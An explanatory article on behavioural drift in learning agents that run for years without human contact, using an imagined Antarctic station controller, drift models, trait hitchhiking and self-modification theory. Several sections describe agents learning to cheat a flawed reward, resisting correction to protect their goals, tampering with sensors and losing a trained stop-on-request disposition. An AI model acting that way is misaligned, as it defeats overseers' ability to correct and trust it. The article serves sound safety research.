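# Behavioural drift in learning agents that run for years without human contact

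## What can change in an agent left to run alone

Behavioural drift is a lasting, unchosen change in an agent's dispositions. An agent here is a program that repeatedly chooses actions in pursuit of a task and sees their results, and a disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. People read the output of most agents now in use, correct their mistakes, install new versions and switch them off. How an agent would change if it kept learning for years without human contact matters to spacecraft designers and software engineers as much as to machine-learning researchers. As of December 2026, nobody has observed such an agent, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from mathematical models, the records of old software and spacecraft, and much shorter experiments.

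An imaginary example is the controller of an unstaffed weather station on the Antarctic plateau. Its operators give it one objective, to keep an unbroken record of temperature and wind. Once a minute it decides how to share battery power among the heaters, the instruments and its own computer. A small neural network forecasts how much power the next few hours will need, and every night the controller adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that training sets and further learning can change. A language model does the planning. Its context, the text available to it when it produces its next output, holds the latest readings and the day's plan. Its memory is a folder of notes and lessons that it writes and later rereads. In the second winter a storm takes down the antenna, and the station receives no messages for five years.

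Before shipping the controller, the operators recorded what it did in a few hundred simulated situations, as a baseline. Suppose that on cold nights it heated the wind instrument until the battery fell to 20%. If in the fourth year it starts turning the heating off at 60% in the same situation, and this unwanted change persists, its behaviour has drifted. If its choices across many situations show that it now favours a full battery over a complete wind record, this is goal drift, in which an agent comes to pursue something other than its assigned objective.

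### Five places where change builds up

The host software is the operating system, the drivers and the program that runs the agent. Small errors build up in its running state, such as working memory that a program never releases. Engineers call the resulting rise in failures software aging. A restart clears the running state, and a restart planned for this purpose is called rejuvenation. Restarting does not fix a full disk or a damaged file.

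After a restart, the controller uses the weights it last saved, which retain everything it had learned by then, good or bad. Continual learning is learning that continues during deployment, on a stream of changing tasks or data, and it has two well-known problems. In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses earlier skills as it trains on new material, so months of polar night might erase what the station's network had learned about summer. In loss of plasticity, a network becomes less able to learn anything new after long training.

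A restart empties the context, but the controller refills it from its notes, so even a small memory can bring back a mistaken lesson within a minute. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this effect on a language-model agent whose instructions described it as careful and alert to uncertainty. He replaced the description with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored how strongly the agent's answers to five risky tasks showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the edited description and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). The test used only five hand-built tasks and one family of models, so it cannot give a general rate, but it shows that stored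 memories can bring back earlier behaviour after the instructions are restored.

Restarting the computer does not reverse changes in the agent's surroundings, such as snow covering the solar panels or batteries wearing out. The agent causes some of these changes itself. If it leaves an instrument unheated for a winter, the instrument ices up, and heating it after that really is a waste of power.

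Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put the way such changes add up into a formula. (A self-evolving agent rewrites its own memory, tools, instructions or weights from its experience.) They write the whole agent system, with its model, context, tools and control flow, as Π, and each update as

Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ),

where τⱼ is the record of what the agent did on task j, rⱼ is the feedback it received, and f is the rule for learning from them. Each version of the agent thus produces the experience that shapes the next version. Nothing in the update rule refers back to Π₀, the agent that its makers tested, and any pull towards the starting point has to come from the design of f or from outside. In practice it mostly comes from outside. Gao and colleagues call self-evolution with no human intervention "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm".

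### Drift, breakdown, adaptation and hidden dispositions

A station may stop recording wind because a connector has corroded. Its controller has then lost an ability, but its dispositions are unchanged. From outside, this can look the same as drift. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) retells a story by Vernor Vinge in which a computer steers a ship of frozen embryos to Alpha Centauri for 10,000 years. Failing parts degrade its memory until it forgets the mission, and a last backup saves the voyage. To an observer, the computer would have seemed to abandon its goal, though the cause was worn hardware.

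Useful adaptation is harder to separate from drift, because a learning agent is supposed to change. If the panels lose a third of their output and the controller lowers the heating but keeps the record complete, it has adapted as its makers hoped. Because agents vary a good deal between trials, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running an agent through the same scenario many times before deployment and treating only behaviour outside that normal spread as possible drift. The spread has to be specific to the kind of situation and to the state the agent has accumulated. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a provider that cannot replay an agent's tool choices and memory updates cannot tell drift from ordinary variation. Even with good records, someone has to judge whether a change serves the objective, and the station is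 no longer in contact with the people who set that objective.

An agent's behaviour can also look new when the agent itself has not changed. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. Its weights had not changed. It had already learned to run right, but this could not be told apart from seeking the coin until the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the result and showed that more varied training could fix the problem: agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed. An agent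 alone for five years will meet many situations that its training never covered, so some of what a returning crew would take for drift may come from dispositions the agent had before it was left alone.

### Why goals have to be inferred

A success rate alone does not show what an agent is pursuing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but the baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The coin often lay on the way, so an agent could collect it without seeking it. Asking the agent does not settle the question either, since a language model's account of its own motives may not match what drives its choices. For this reason Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift from trades in a simulated stock market. They measured the share of its budget that an agent put into stocks matching its assigned goal, and compared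 it with the share in an undisturbed baseline run. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a drift score of 0.2.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that even a competent agent's behaviour in one environment only partly determines what it will do in another. In their example, a medical program chooses between two treatments. An observer knows exactly how patients fare under each, and wants to predict the program's choice for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models of the disease fit the observations equally well. Under one, the first treatment gives good results in 20% of these new patients and the second in 80%; under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The program's choice depends on which model it has learned, and the observer cannot find that out by watching it choose for the original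 patients. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On that view, saying that a system has a goal means reporting how well a formal model fits it.

Someone who accepts this can still say that an agent's goals have drifted, if they compare its behaviour in many situations and use the same situations at both dates. Odd behaviour on a single night at the station would be weak evidence of drift.

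### What human contact supplies

When its link fails, an agent most obviously loses human correction. In December 2025 the Perseverance rover made the first drives on Mars that an AI model had planned. Before the drives, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, as JPL reported in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The Antarctic controller can check its behaviour only against its own measure of success. If that measure is flawed, each night of learning fits the behaviour a little more closely to the flaw.

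People also test agents. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, calls for operators and maintainers to repeat old tests at intervals to check whether updates or continued learning have damaged previously verified skills. Without a tester to choose the situations, a lone agent mostly meets those that its own conduct leads to. For example, a controller that never heats the wind instrument in deep cold will not discover that it had enough power to do so.

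An agent without human contact also loses access to updates and repairs from its makers. A software update in late 2023 gave Perseverance an onboard planner that raised its science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) describes how engineers revived thrusters on a probe launched in 1977, decades after their predecessors had given up on them. An agent without contact keeps every fault it had when the link went down, including those its makers discover later.

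A simple timer can reboot a frozen computer, so human restarts seem easier to do without, but a person also decides which state to go back to. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state. A reset returns some part of the state to its value at deployment, and a rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint saved after deployment that somebody, or some test, has judged to be good. With nobody there, the agent must make that judgement itself or follow a rule written years before.

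Finally, the agent stops receiving new goals. The station's research programme may close in the second year, and the controller will go on saving power for a record that nobody wants. It will also have to apply the words "unbroken record" to conditions that its operators never considered.

Contact with other agents does not replace contact with humans. Five controllers at separate stations could notice when one stopped responding and reboot it, which would help with breakdowns, but none of them would know more than the others about what the operators would now want. Agents can also pass errors to one another. *Agent Drift* (2026), a simulation study of groups of language-model agents, describes drift that reinforces itself through shared memory even though no agent's weights change.

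### Where long silence is plausible

The clearest case is a probe sent to another star. At Alpha Centauri, it would wait more than eight years for Earth to answer a question. Hein and Baxter point out that present probes can protect themselves by entering a safe mode but wait for orders when they meet something new, which a probe at that distance could not do. Their simplest star probe, the "Explorer", carries software trained before launch, and they expect it to achieve close to nothing in surroundings unlike its training data. (They wrote before large language models, which cope with unfamiliar material far better.) Their "Philosopher" probe would set its own research programme on arrival and might rewrite its own code, including the function that defines success. They leave open how to make sure that such a machine does no harm.

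*Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) describes an earlier design in which a star probe's AI travels in storage and starts work near the target star, where there is enough power to run it. This would remove decades of possible drift, but the AI would still be out of human contact after arrival. On Earth, an agent can lose contact when a seabed observatory's cable is cut, or when the owner of a rented server stops reading what the agent there sends.

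Spacecraft now in flight are far from running for years without human contact. In 2020 the only antenna able to command Voyager 2 closed for an upgrade that was to take about 11 months. The team put the probe into a "quiescent" state, according to JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Antenna Upgrades to Affect Voyager Communications*, and relied on onboard fault protection to handle anything unexpected. The probe kept sending data throughout, and JPL's *NASA Contacts Voyager 2 Using Upgraded Deep Space Network Dish* dates the next commands to 29 October, after a gap of about seven months. A later pause, from May 2025 to February 2026, left brief windows for commands in August and December, according to Smithsonian magazine's *NASA Engineers Revive Long-Dormant Thrusters on Voyager 1* (2025).

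Perseverance has more freedom. Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that the rover's planner revised the schedule an average of 16 times a day over more than 700 Martian days. But the planner only schedules activities that scientists and engineers on Earth have requested; it does not choose the mission's aims. In *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026), NASA still treats handling faults without people as a challenge to be met. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that the company plans to fly a mission that year that will need no commands from the ground after it separates from its rocket. Flying without commands is not enough to cause drift, which requires learning without correction.

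The evidence is limited partly by scale. At one decision a minute, the Antarctic controller makes about 2.6 million decisions in five years. It would pass the Perseverance planner's total of roughly 11,000 revisions in eight days. The stock-trading agents of Arike and colleagues completed at most 30 rounds in the scored part of a run, and the Emergence World study followed its agents for 15 days. Game-playing networks take more steps, with the *CoinRun* agents training for 200 million, but they do so in a simulator, where levels restart and batteries don't wear out.

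## Mathematical models of slow change

No experiment has lasted five years, so any statement about the fifth year depends on an assumption about how small changes add up. The simplest assumption is a random walk, in which nothing opposes the daily changes. Another model adds a pull back towards a fixed point, and in a third, rewards favour some behaviours over others. Agents that follow these models can behave almost the same way for the first few weeks but very differently later.

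One disposition of the Antarctic controller is the battery level at which it stops heating the wind instrument. This cut-off was 20% at deployment. The variable x measures how far the cut-off has shifted, scaled so that x = 1 is the smallest unacceptable shift. If the operators would accept any cut-off below 60%, x = 1 is a shift of 40 percentage points.

### Random steps, a pull and a push

In a random walk, tomorrow's shift is today's shift plus a random step:

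xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + εₜ.

Suppose the steps have a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.01, or 0.4 points of battery. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of days. After 1,825 days it is 0.01 × √1,825 ≈ 0.43, which puts the cut-off near 3% or 37%. The typical shift would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to reach 1.

Now let something undo 1% of the accumulated shift every day:

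xₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₜ + εₜ, with k = 0.01.

The pull removes more the further x strays, so the spread stops growing once the pull removes as much variance each day as the random steps add. This happens at a variance of σ²/(2k − k²), where σ is the step size. The standard deviation is then about 0.07, or 3 points of battery. The spread gets close to this level within a year and stays there, however long the run. *Drift No More?* (2025) models long conversations with language models in much the same way, with drift that settles at an equilibrium.

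Random steps have no preferred direction, but a flawed reward or a misread sensor could push the same way every day. A push of 0.001 a day is only a tenth of the random step. Without a pull it passes 1 on day 1,000 and reaches 1.8 after five years, with the cut-off at 93%. With the pull, it levels off where the two balance, at 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. (A reset would return x to zero but leave the push in place.)

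| Process | Shift after 20 days | Shift after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps, no pull | 0.045 | 0.43 |
| Random steps, 1% pull | 0.041 | 0.07 |
| Steady push, no pull | 0.020 | 1.8 |
| Steady push, 1% pull | 0.018 | 0.10 |

A 20-day experiment could hardly show whether there was a pull. It probably wouldn't reveal the push either, because the random steps would hide it. With one agent, it would take about 400 days for the push to move x by twice the typical random shift (0.4 against 0.2). Observing 20 copies for 20 days would work equally well, provided the push was the same in all of them.

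The figure of 0.43 also assumes that each day's step is independent of the last. If the controller repeats the same error for ten days before switching to a new one, the typical shift after five years is 0.1 × √182.5 ≈ 1.35, which exceeds the limit. An agent also has many dispositions, and each one that changes by independent daily steps has about a 2% chance of ending year five more than 1 from its starting point. If 100 of them change independently of each other, the chance that at least one ends that far away is about 86%.

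### Dispositions that rewards never test

In a learning agent, the pull comes mostly from reward. If the cut-off rises so far that the wind instrument ices up, the record gets worse and later updates lower the cut-off again. This pull is towards whatever earns the most reward now, which may not be the baseline. Designers can add a pull towards the baseline by penalising outputs that the original model would have been unlikely to produce, but the penalty normally applies only in situations that come up during learning.

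Neither kind of pull acts on a disposition that is never tested. Suppose the makers trained the station's planner to stop work when a visitor asks it to. For five years nobody visits, so no reward depends on how it would respond. Its notes fill up with lessons about never interrupting the record, which could change how it would respond. If the planner's weights were also being updated, changes made for other tasks could shift the same response, because a network uses many of its weights for several tasks.

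Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal make a general argument of this kind in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*. They compare alignment to an orderly physical state that needs a constant supply of energy, with selection by developers as the energy. They argue that if developers select too hard against a fixed set of measurements, models drift in ways the measurements do not detect. As evidence, they cite a familiar training failure in which a language model that learns from a fixed automatic scorer eventually produces words, such as "wedding" and "family", that score well whether or not they make sense. They admit that the likeness to thermodynamics is probably a coincidence. The argument also gives no rate of drift, and a disposition that is not under selection stays the same unless something else changes it.

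What happens when a reward cannot separate two behaviours is easier to see in a small model. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from an alignment research group, studies an agent that chooses among three actions by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded actions more probable. Two of the actions earn the same reward r, and the third earns less. Each action has a score that sets its probability, and an average update changes the score of action i in proportion to

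πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where πᵢ is the action's probability and r̄ the average reward. For the two equally good actions the bracket is the same, so the one the agent already chooses more often gets the larger increase. The logarithm of the ratio π₁/π₂ changes in proportion to (π₁ − π₂)(r − r̄), which is positive whenever action 1 is ahead. Its lead therefore keeps growing.

If the two actions start level, chance decides which one the agent comes to favour. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point ended with very different habits, depending on which actions the agent happened to sample early on. Small batches and large learning steps widened the spread. Chance acts early and the result then stays fixed, because once the agent has given up the worst action, both of the others earn exactly the average, the bracketed term is zero and learning stops. In a real station, where rewards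 vary with the weather, chance could keep shifting the balance for longer.

Another version replaces the actions with two motives, one that leads to good work everywhere and one that leads to equally good work during training but failure elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two looked identical throughout training but behaved differently in new situations. Geodesic warns that such toy models do not prove that the same thing happens in language models. It cites one experiment that comes closer, in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) built language models as deliberate mixtures of policies and found that RL could produce similar learning.

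The version of the model most relevant to long runs has unequal rewards. Honest work earns the reward on 80% of tasks, while a cheat collects it every time without doing the task. An agent that starts with little tendency to cheat learns honest work first, then shifts to cheating after enough further updates. In the smooth version of the model, which has no sampling noise, this shift always happens eventually. An agent that behaves well at deployment and through its first year could therefore still learn to cheat later, if the reward has a flaw and the agent ever tries the behaviour that exploits it.

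### Selection and the Price equation

In 1970 George Price showed that when selection acts on a population, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success, plus a term for offspring that differ from their parents. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning, where each member of the population is a situation paired with a response the agent might give to it.

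Let Pₜ(i) be the probability of pair i at update t, and let sᵢ be a score for how strongly the pair shows some trait. The average level of the trait is T = Σ Pₜ(i)sᵢ. Let ωᵢ = Pₜ₊₁(i)/Pₜ(i), the factor by which the update multiplies the probability of the pair. This factor plays the part of relative reproductive success. Its average is 1, because the new probabilities must also add up to 1. If the scores stay fixed, the change in the trait is

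ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s),

where E is the average under the old probabilities. If the update also changes the scores themselves, by Δs, the equation gains a second term, E[ωΔs]. That can happen when the trait is a pattern inside the network, since learning may change how the network represents it.

For example, suppose a fifth of the planner's plans leave the radio receiver off and, for unrelated reasons, also time the heaters better. An update that rewards the better timing makes these plans 10% more probable, so ω is 1.1 for them and 0.975 for the rest. The covariance is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02, and the share of plans with the radio off rises from 20% to 22%, though no reward depended on the radio. Soubki and colleagues call this effect trait hitchhiking. They compare it to the results of Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who from 1959 bred silver foxes only for tameness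 and within a few generations also had foxes with floppy ears and spotted coats.

For a trait that is either present or absent, with frequency p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in ω between responses with and without the trait. This is zero when p is zero, so selection cannot spread a trait that never occurs. This offers only limited protection, because a language model gives some small probability to almost any response, and a new note in memory can make a very rare response likely.

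### Tests on language models

Soubki and colleagues first simulated an agent with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the action. The trait was not part of the reward, but the researchers made it more common among high-quality actions in one case and less common in another. Over 2,000 updates, the trait rose in the first case and fell in the second, as the equation requires.

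They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control group had no hints. After 100 updates, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a 512-question test. The effect of a hint stayed near zero in the other groups. The covariances, summed over the run, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every group, on a scale where following every wrong hint counts as about 1.

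This experiment is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the simulation. When hints are usually right, following them is a good way to earn the reward, so the habit contributed to success. The result is just as worrying for an agent left alone. A controller can learn to rely on a sensor that is right through two winters, and it will still rely on that sensor when it fails.

In the third test, the researchers tracked 15 features, which are recurring patterns in a network's internal activity, as a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, went through 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Predicted and measured changes from one update to the next had a correlation of 0.98, and the slope of the line relating them was 1.02, where 1 would be a perfect match. To hold the scores fixed, the researchers froze the part of the network where they measured the features, which the builders of a working agent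 may not be able to do. The features levelled off after three to five updates, although the model kept improving at mathematics. A straight-line forecast from the first few updates would therefore have been badly wrong.

The Price equation is an identity, true of any change in probabilities whatever its cause, so its close fit is not a success in forecasting. Calculating ω also requires the models from both before and after the update. The experiments show that researchers can estimate the terms from samples and trace a change in behaviour to selection. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting tool. Forecasting behaviour in year five would require a further rule for how the covariance changes as the agent learns.

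A second account, Trait Selection Decomposition, appeared a month later in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research aimed to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. They report verifying the framework across RL pipelines and models. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

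*Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which an agent can approach each task either by thinking about what earns reward or by using habits specific to the task. Each approach improves with practice, and practice on one task helps somewhat on others. On a single task, thinking about reward takes over only if it works better from the start or improves fast enough to catch up. Adding tasks favours thinking about reward, as long as it has an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the habits do. The model assumes that getting better at one approach does nothing for the other, which the post calls probably unrealistic. If the prediction holds, an agent with one narrow job would tend to develop habits specific to that job, while an agent with a wide range of work would be more likely to become a general reward-seeker.

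### How fast a rare trait could spread

In a common model of steady selection, each update adds a fixed amount to a trait's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that show the trait. The log-odds are −6.91 when the trait appears in 0.1% of responses and 0 when it appears in half of them. If each update adds 0.01, the trait goes from 0.1% to 50% in about 690 updates.

At one update a night, the trait would reach 1% after 231 nights, 10% after 471, 50% after 691 (a little under two years) and 90% after 910. Someone who inspected the agent after seven months would find the trait in one response out of a hundred and might reasonably ignore it. Starting from one in a million instead of one in a thousand only doubles the time to reach 50%, to about 1,380 nights. However, the smooth formula becomes unreliable at such low frequencies, because a behaviour can't be rewarded until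 it occurs, and a controller that makes one decision a minute would show a one-in-a-million behaviour about once in two years.

The assumption that the step stays at 0.01 matters even more. In Geodesic's model, the update to an action depends on how often the agent takes it, so a rare behaviour gains more slowly than a common one. With two actions, the log-odds change in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the behaviour. If the step is 0.01 when the trait stands at 50%, it is only about 0.00004 at 0.1%, and the same climb takes roughly 25,000 updates, or 69 years at one update a night. Depending on which of these two reasonable assumptions is used, the trait takes over either well within a five-year run or long after it ends. Real networks probably differ from both, since learning in one situation carries over to others.

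### The missing numbers

Published estimates do not establish how soon drift sets in. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives an order-of-magnitude figure of about 1,000 interactions before an agent's behaviour diverges. The survey credits the figure to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework for controlling what agents keep in long-term memory. According to Chu, the figure comes from a simulation based on a diffusion model, a random walk in continuous time.

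In a model of that kind, the time to divergence depends on the step size and threshold the modeller chooses. For the typical shift to reach 1 after 1,000 interactions, each step must be about 0.032. Halving the step size raises the time to 4,000 interactions. A pull of 1% per interaction back toward the starting point would hold the typical shift at 0.22 however long the agent ran. It is also unclear what counts as an interaction for an agent working alone. The station controller makes 1,000 decisions in 17 hours, whereas 1,000 nightly updates take 2.7 years.

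In the simulation in *Agent Drift*, drift became detectable much earlier, after a median of 73 interactions. It also sped up, with a stability score falling by 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first hundred and by 0.19 per 50 between the 300th and the 400th. This amounts to reversing the sign of the pull, so that each shift makes the next one larger. If x grew by 1% of itself every day, a shift of 0.01 would pass 1 after about 460 days. These figures are also projections from a model, and they cannot show whether real agents behave this way.

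Measurements on real language models suggest that the push depends heavily on circumstances. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) assigned agents a side on a contested policy issue and questioned them over repeated rounds. In all five models tested without discussion, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. When the agents discussed the issue with one another, those running GPT-4.1 stayed in separate camps, those running Claude Sonnet 5 did so only partly, and those running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their camps. A lone agent might therefore face less of a push than one in a group. However, 20 rounds could be too few to reveal a slow push, since a push of 0.001 a round would move an agent by only 0.02 in that time, far too little to make it change sides.

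Nobody has measured the push and the pull together in an agent that learns for months, and neither is likely to stay constant. The push changes when a sensor starts to fail or the notes fill up with one kind of lesson. The pull can weaken as a network loses plasticity, because a network that learns poorly also corrects itself poorly. In the worked example, if the pull fell from 1% a day to 0.1% and the push stayed the same, the shift would level off at 1 instead of 0.1, reaching 0.84 by the end of year five.

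## Would an agent protect its own goals?

So far, only rewards and penalties added by designers have pulled the agent back towards the baseline. A capable agent might also resist drift itself by refusing changes to its own goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expected any sufficiently advanced AI system to do this unless its makers deliberately counteracted the tendency.

An agent that can rewrite itself decides whether to do so using the goals it has at that moment. Suppose the Antarctic controller could accept or reject an update that would make it favour a full battery over a complete wind record. It predicts that it will record 98% of hours if it rejects the update and 60% if it accepts. After the update, it would rate the second outcome highly because the battery would always be full. But it makes the decision before the update, while its goal is still a complete wind record,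 so it rejects the update.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) illustrates why an agent would protect its goals with the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books and then works against everything it once pursued. He allows a few unusual exceptions, in which an agent might delete part of a goal that takes up too much storage, or give itself a desire for revenge to make its threats credible. A later paper, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds bargains, such as a very poor system accepting payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goals. The revenge and bargaining exceptions would not apply to a lone station, which has nobody to threaten or bargain with.

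### The theorem and its conditions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument as a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step, the agent in their model chooses an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that maps everything the agent has seen so far to its next action. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1, instead of its next policy. The agent maximises the sum of future scores, with a score k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating this sum.

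| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goals it will have then | either policy | changes its goals to ones that are always met |
| Ignorant | its present goals | its present policy | may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present goals | the policy it will have then | makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. In the paper's example, a chess program exploits a bug in its text interface to replace its goal of winning with a constant. The ignorant agent plans as if its current policy would choose all its later actions, so it is indifferent between a harmless modification and a ruinous one.

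Everitt and colleagues proved that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to acts just as well by the original utility function. If the agent switched to a policy that would act worse in some situation that could come next, its expected score would be lower than if it had kept the old policy, so an optimal agent would not switch. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a definite gain. The newer theorem holds even if the agent chooses at random between equally good options.

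The theorem assumes a perfect optimiser that knows which of its actions will modify it. Such an agent could still tamper with its sensors, so the chess program might still make the board report a win. It would also protect its original utility function even if that function wasn't what the designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist correction, and that if its goals were meant to develop through learning, it would have a reason to stop learning. It might also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the expected score.

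### Does the agent have a goal it could protect?

The station's operators wrote "keep an unbroken record" into the planner's instructions, but the forecasting network contains no such sentence. The CoinRun agents, which had learned to run right, also had no written goal to compare with a proposed change.

Omohundro expects capable agents to make their goals explicit, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, and other agents can take its money along the way. Competitors exploit only the inconsistencies they have found, but an agent that inspects itself could look for all of them. He relies on a theorem from economics that an agent nobody can exploit in this way must behave as if it maximised some utility function. The theorem concerns only the agent's choices and does not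 imply that the machine stores a utility function.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, and that an AI would need a similar mixture of values to cope with an unpredictable world. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a related gap in the argument that agents will resist being switched off, because staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. This objection is weaker against the argument that agents will protect their goals, since an agent that gives fixed weights to several goals would still do worse by its own standard if it changed the weights. That argument fails if the weights vary with circumstances, as they do in people, because the agent then has no single standard by which to judge the change.

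### Can it foresee and control its own learning?

To protect its goals, the controller would have to predict how tonight's update will change its behaviour. Trait hitchhiking makes this hard, since an update that improves the timing of the heaters might also produce more plans that leave the radio off. The controller could apply the update to a copy of itself, run the copy through the baseline simulations and keep the update only if the copy passed. This would catch only the changes that show up in those simulations.

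Small risks also add up. If each nightly update has one chance in a thousand of damaging the goal unnoticed, the chance of at least one such failure in five years is 1 − 0.999¹⁸²⁵ ≈ 84%. At one in a million, it is about 0.2%. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concludes from this kind of reasoning that an AI is practically certain to fail eventually unless it proves its modifications correct. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are feasible for learning systems that nobody can interpret.

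Most learning agents never choose their own updates. Everitt and colleagues note that standard methods such as Q-learning, in which a program revises its estimates of how good each action is as rewards come in, do not count as self-modification in their model, because the learning rule is part of one fixed policy even though the agent's behaviour changes. Such an agent can drift a long way without making a choice that the theorem rules out. At the station, the planner writes its own notes and so has some control over its memory, but a script carries out the nightly weight updates. The planner could influence those updates only through the situations it creates for the network to learn from.

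### Slightly imperfect agents

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent is not quite a perfect optimiser. Their ε-optimiser is an agent whose expected total score, after discounting, is at most ε below the best possible. It can adopt a policy that will do great harm later if discounting makes the harm look small today. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, and the agent can afford a shortfall of ε, so the expected loss at step t can be as large as

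min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

where the second term is the most that an agent can lose.

With one step a day and γ = 0.99, that maximum is 100. If ε is 0.01, the bound rises from 0.01 to 100 in about 916 days, or two and a half years. If a more patient agent has γ = 0.999 and its shortfall is the same fraction of its maximum, the bound takes about 25 years to reach that maximum.

In the worst case that Tětek and colleagues construct, each policy hands over to the next in a fixed sequence. All of them act perfectly up to a certain step, after which every policy picks the worst action. With the first set of numbers, the station would act perfectly for 917 days before this happened, so comparing its conduct with the baseline during that time would reveal no drift.

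Other kinds of error do not grow in this way. A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor has the same limit on its losses at every step, though that limit can be high from the start. With γ = 0.99, an agent loses at most 2 points out of 100 from an error of 0.01 in its utility function. For an error of 0.01 in its beliefs, the limit is 99.5 points, and an agent can lose at least half of that.

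These results are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every imperfect agent to perform so badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any step, that its utility function neither rewards nor punishes rewriting, and that nobody corrects it. The last assumption fits the station well, but the first does not. An agent whose choices stayed within ε of the best in every situation would never lose more than ε. Larger losses are possible because the agent's later policies need not meet the standard that its first one met.

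### Copying a goal exactly

An agent that refuses to change its written goal could still lose it to a damaged disk. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that digital error correction can practically eliminate this risk. They also argue that once AI can do every task as well as a person, an institution run by AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

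The simplest form of error correction is to keep several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. Suppose a bit has a chance p of one in a million of flipping, independently in each of three copies. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies flip, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²,

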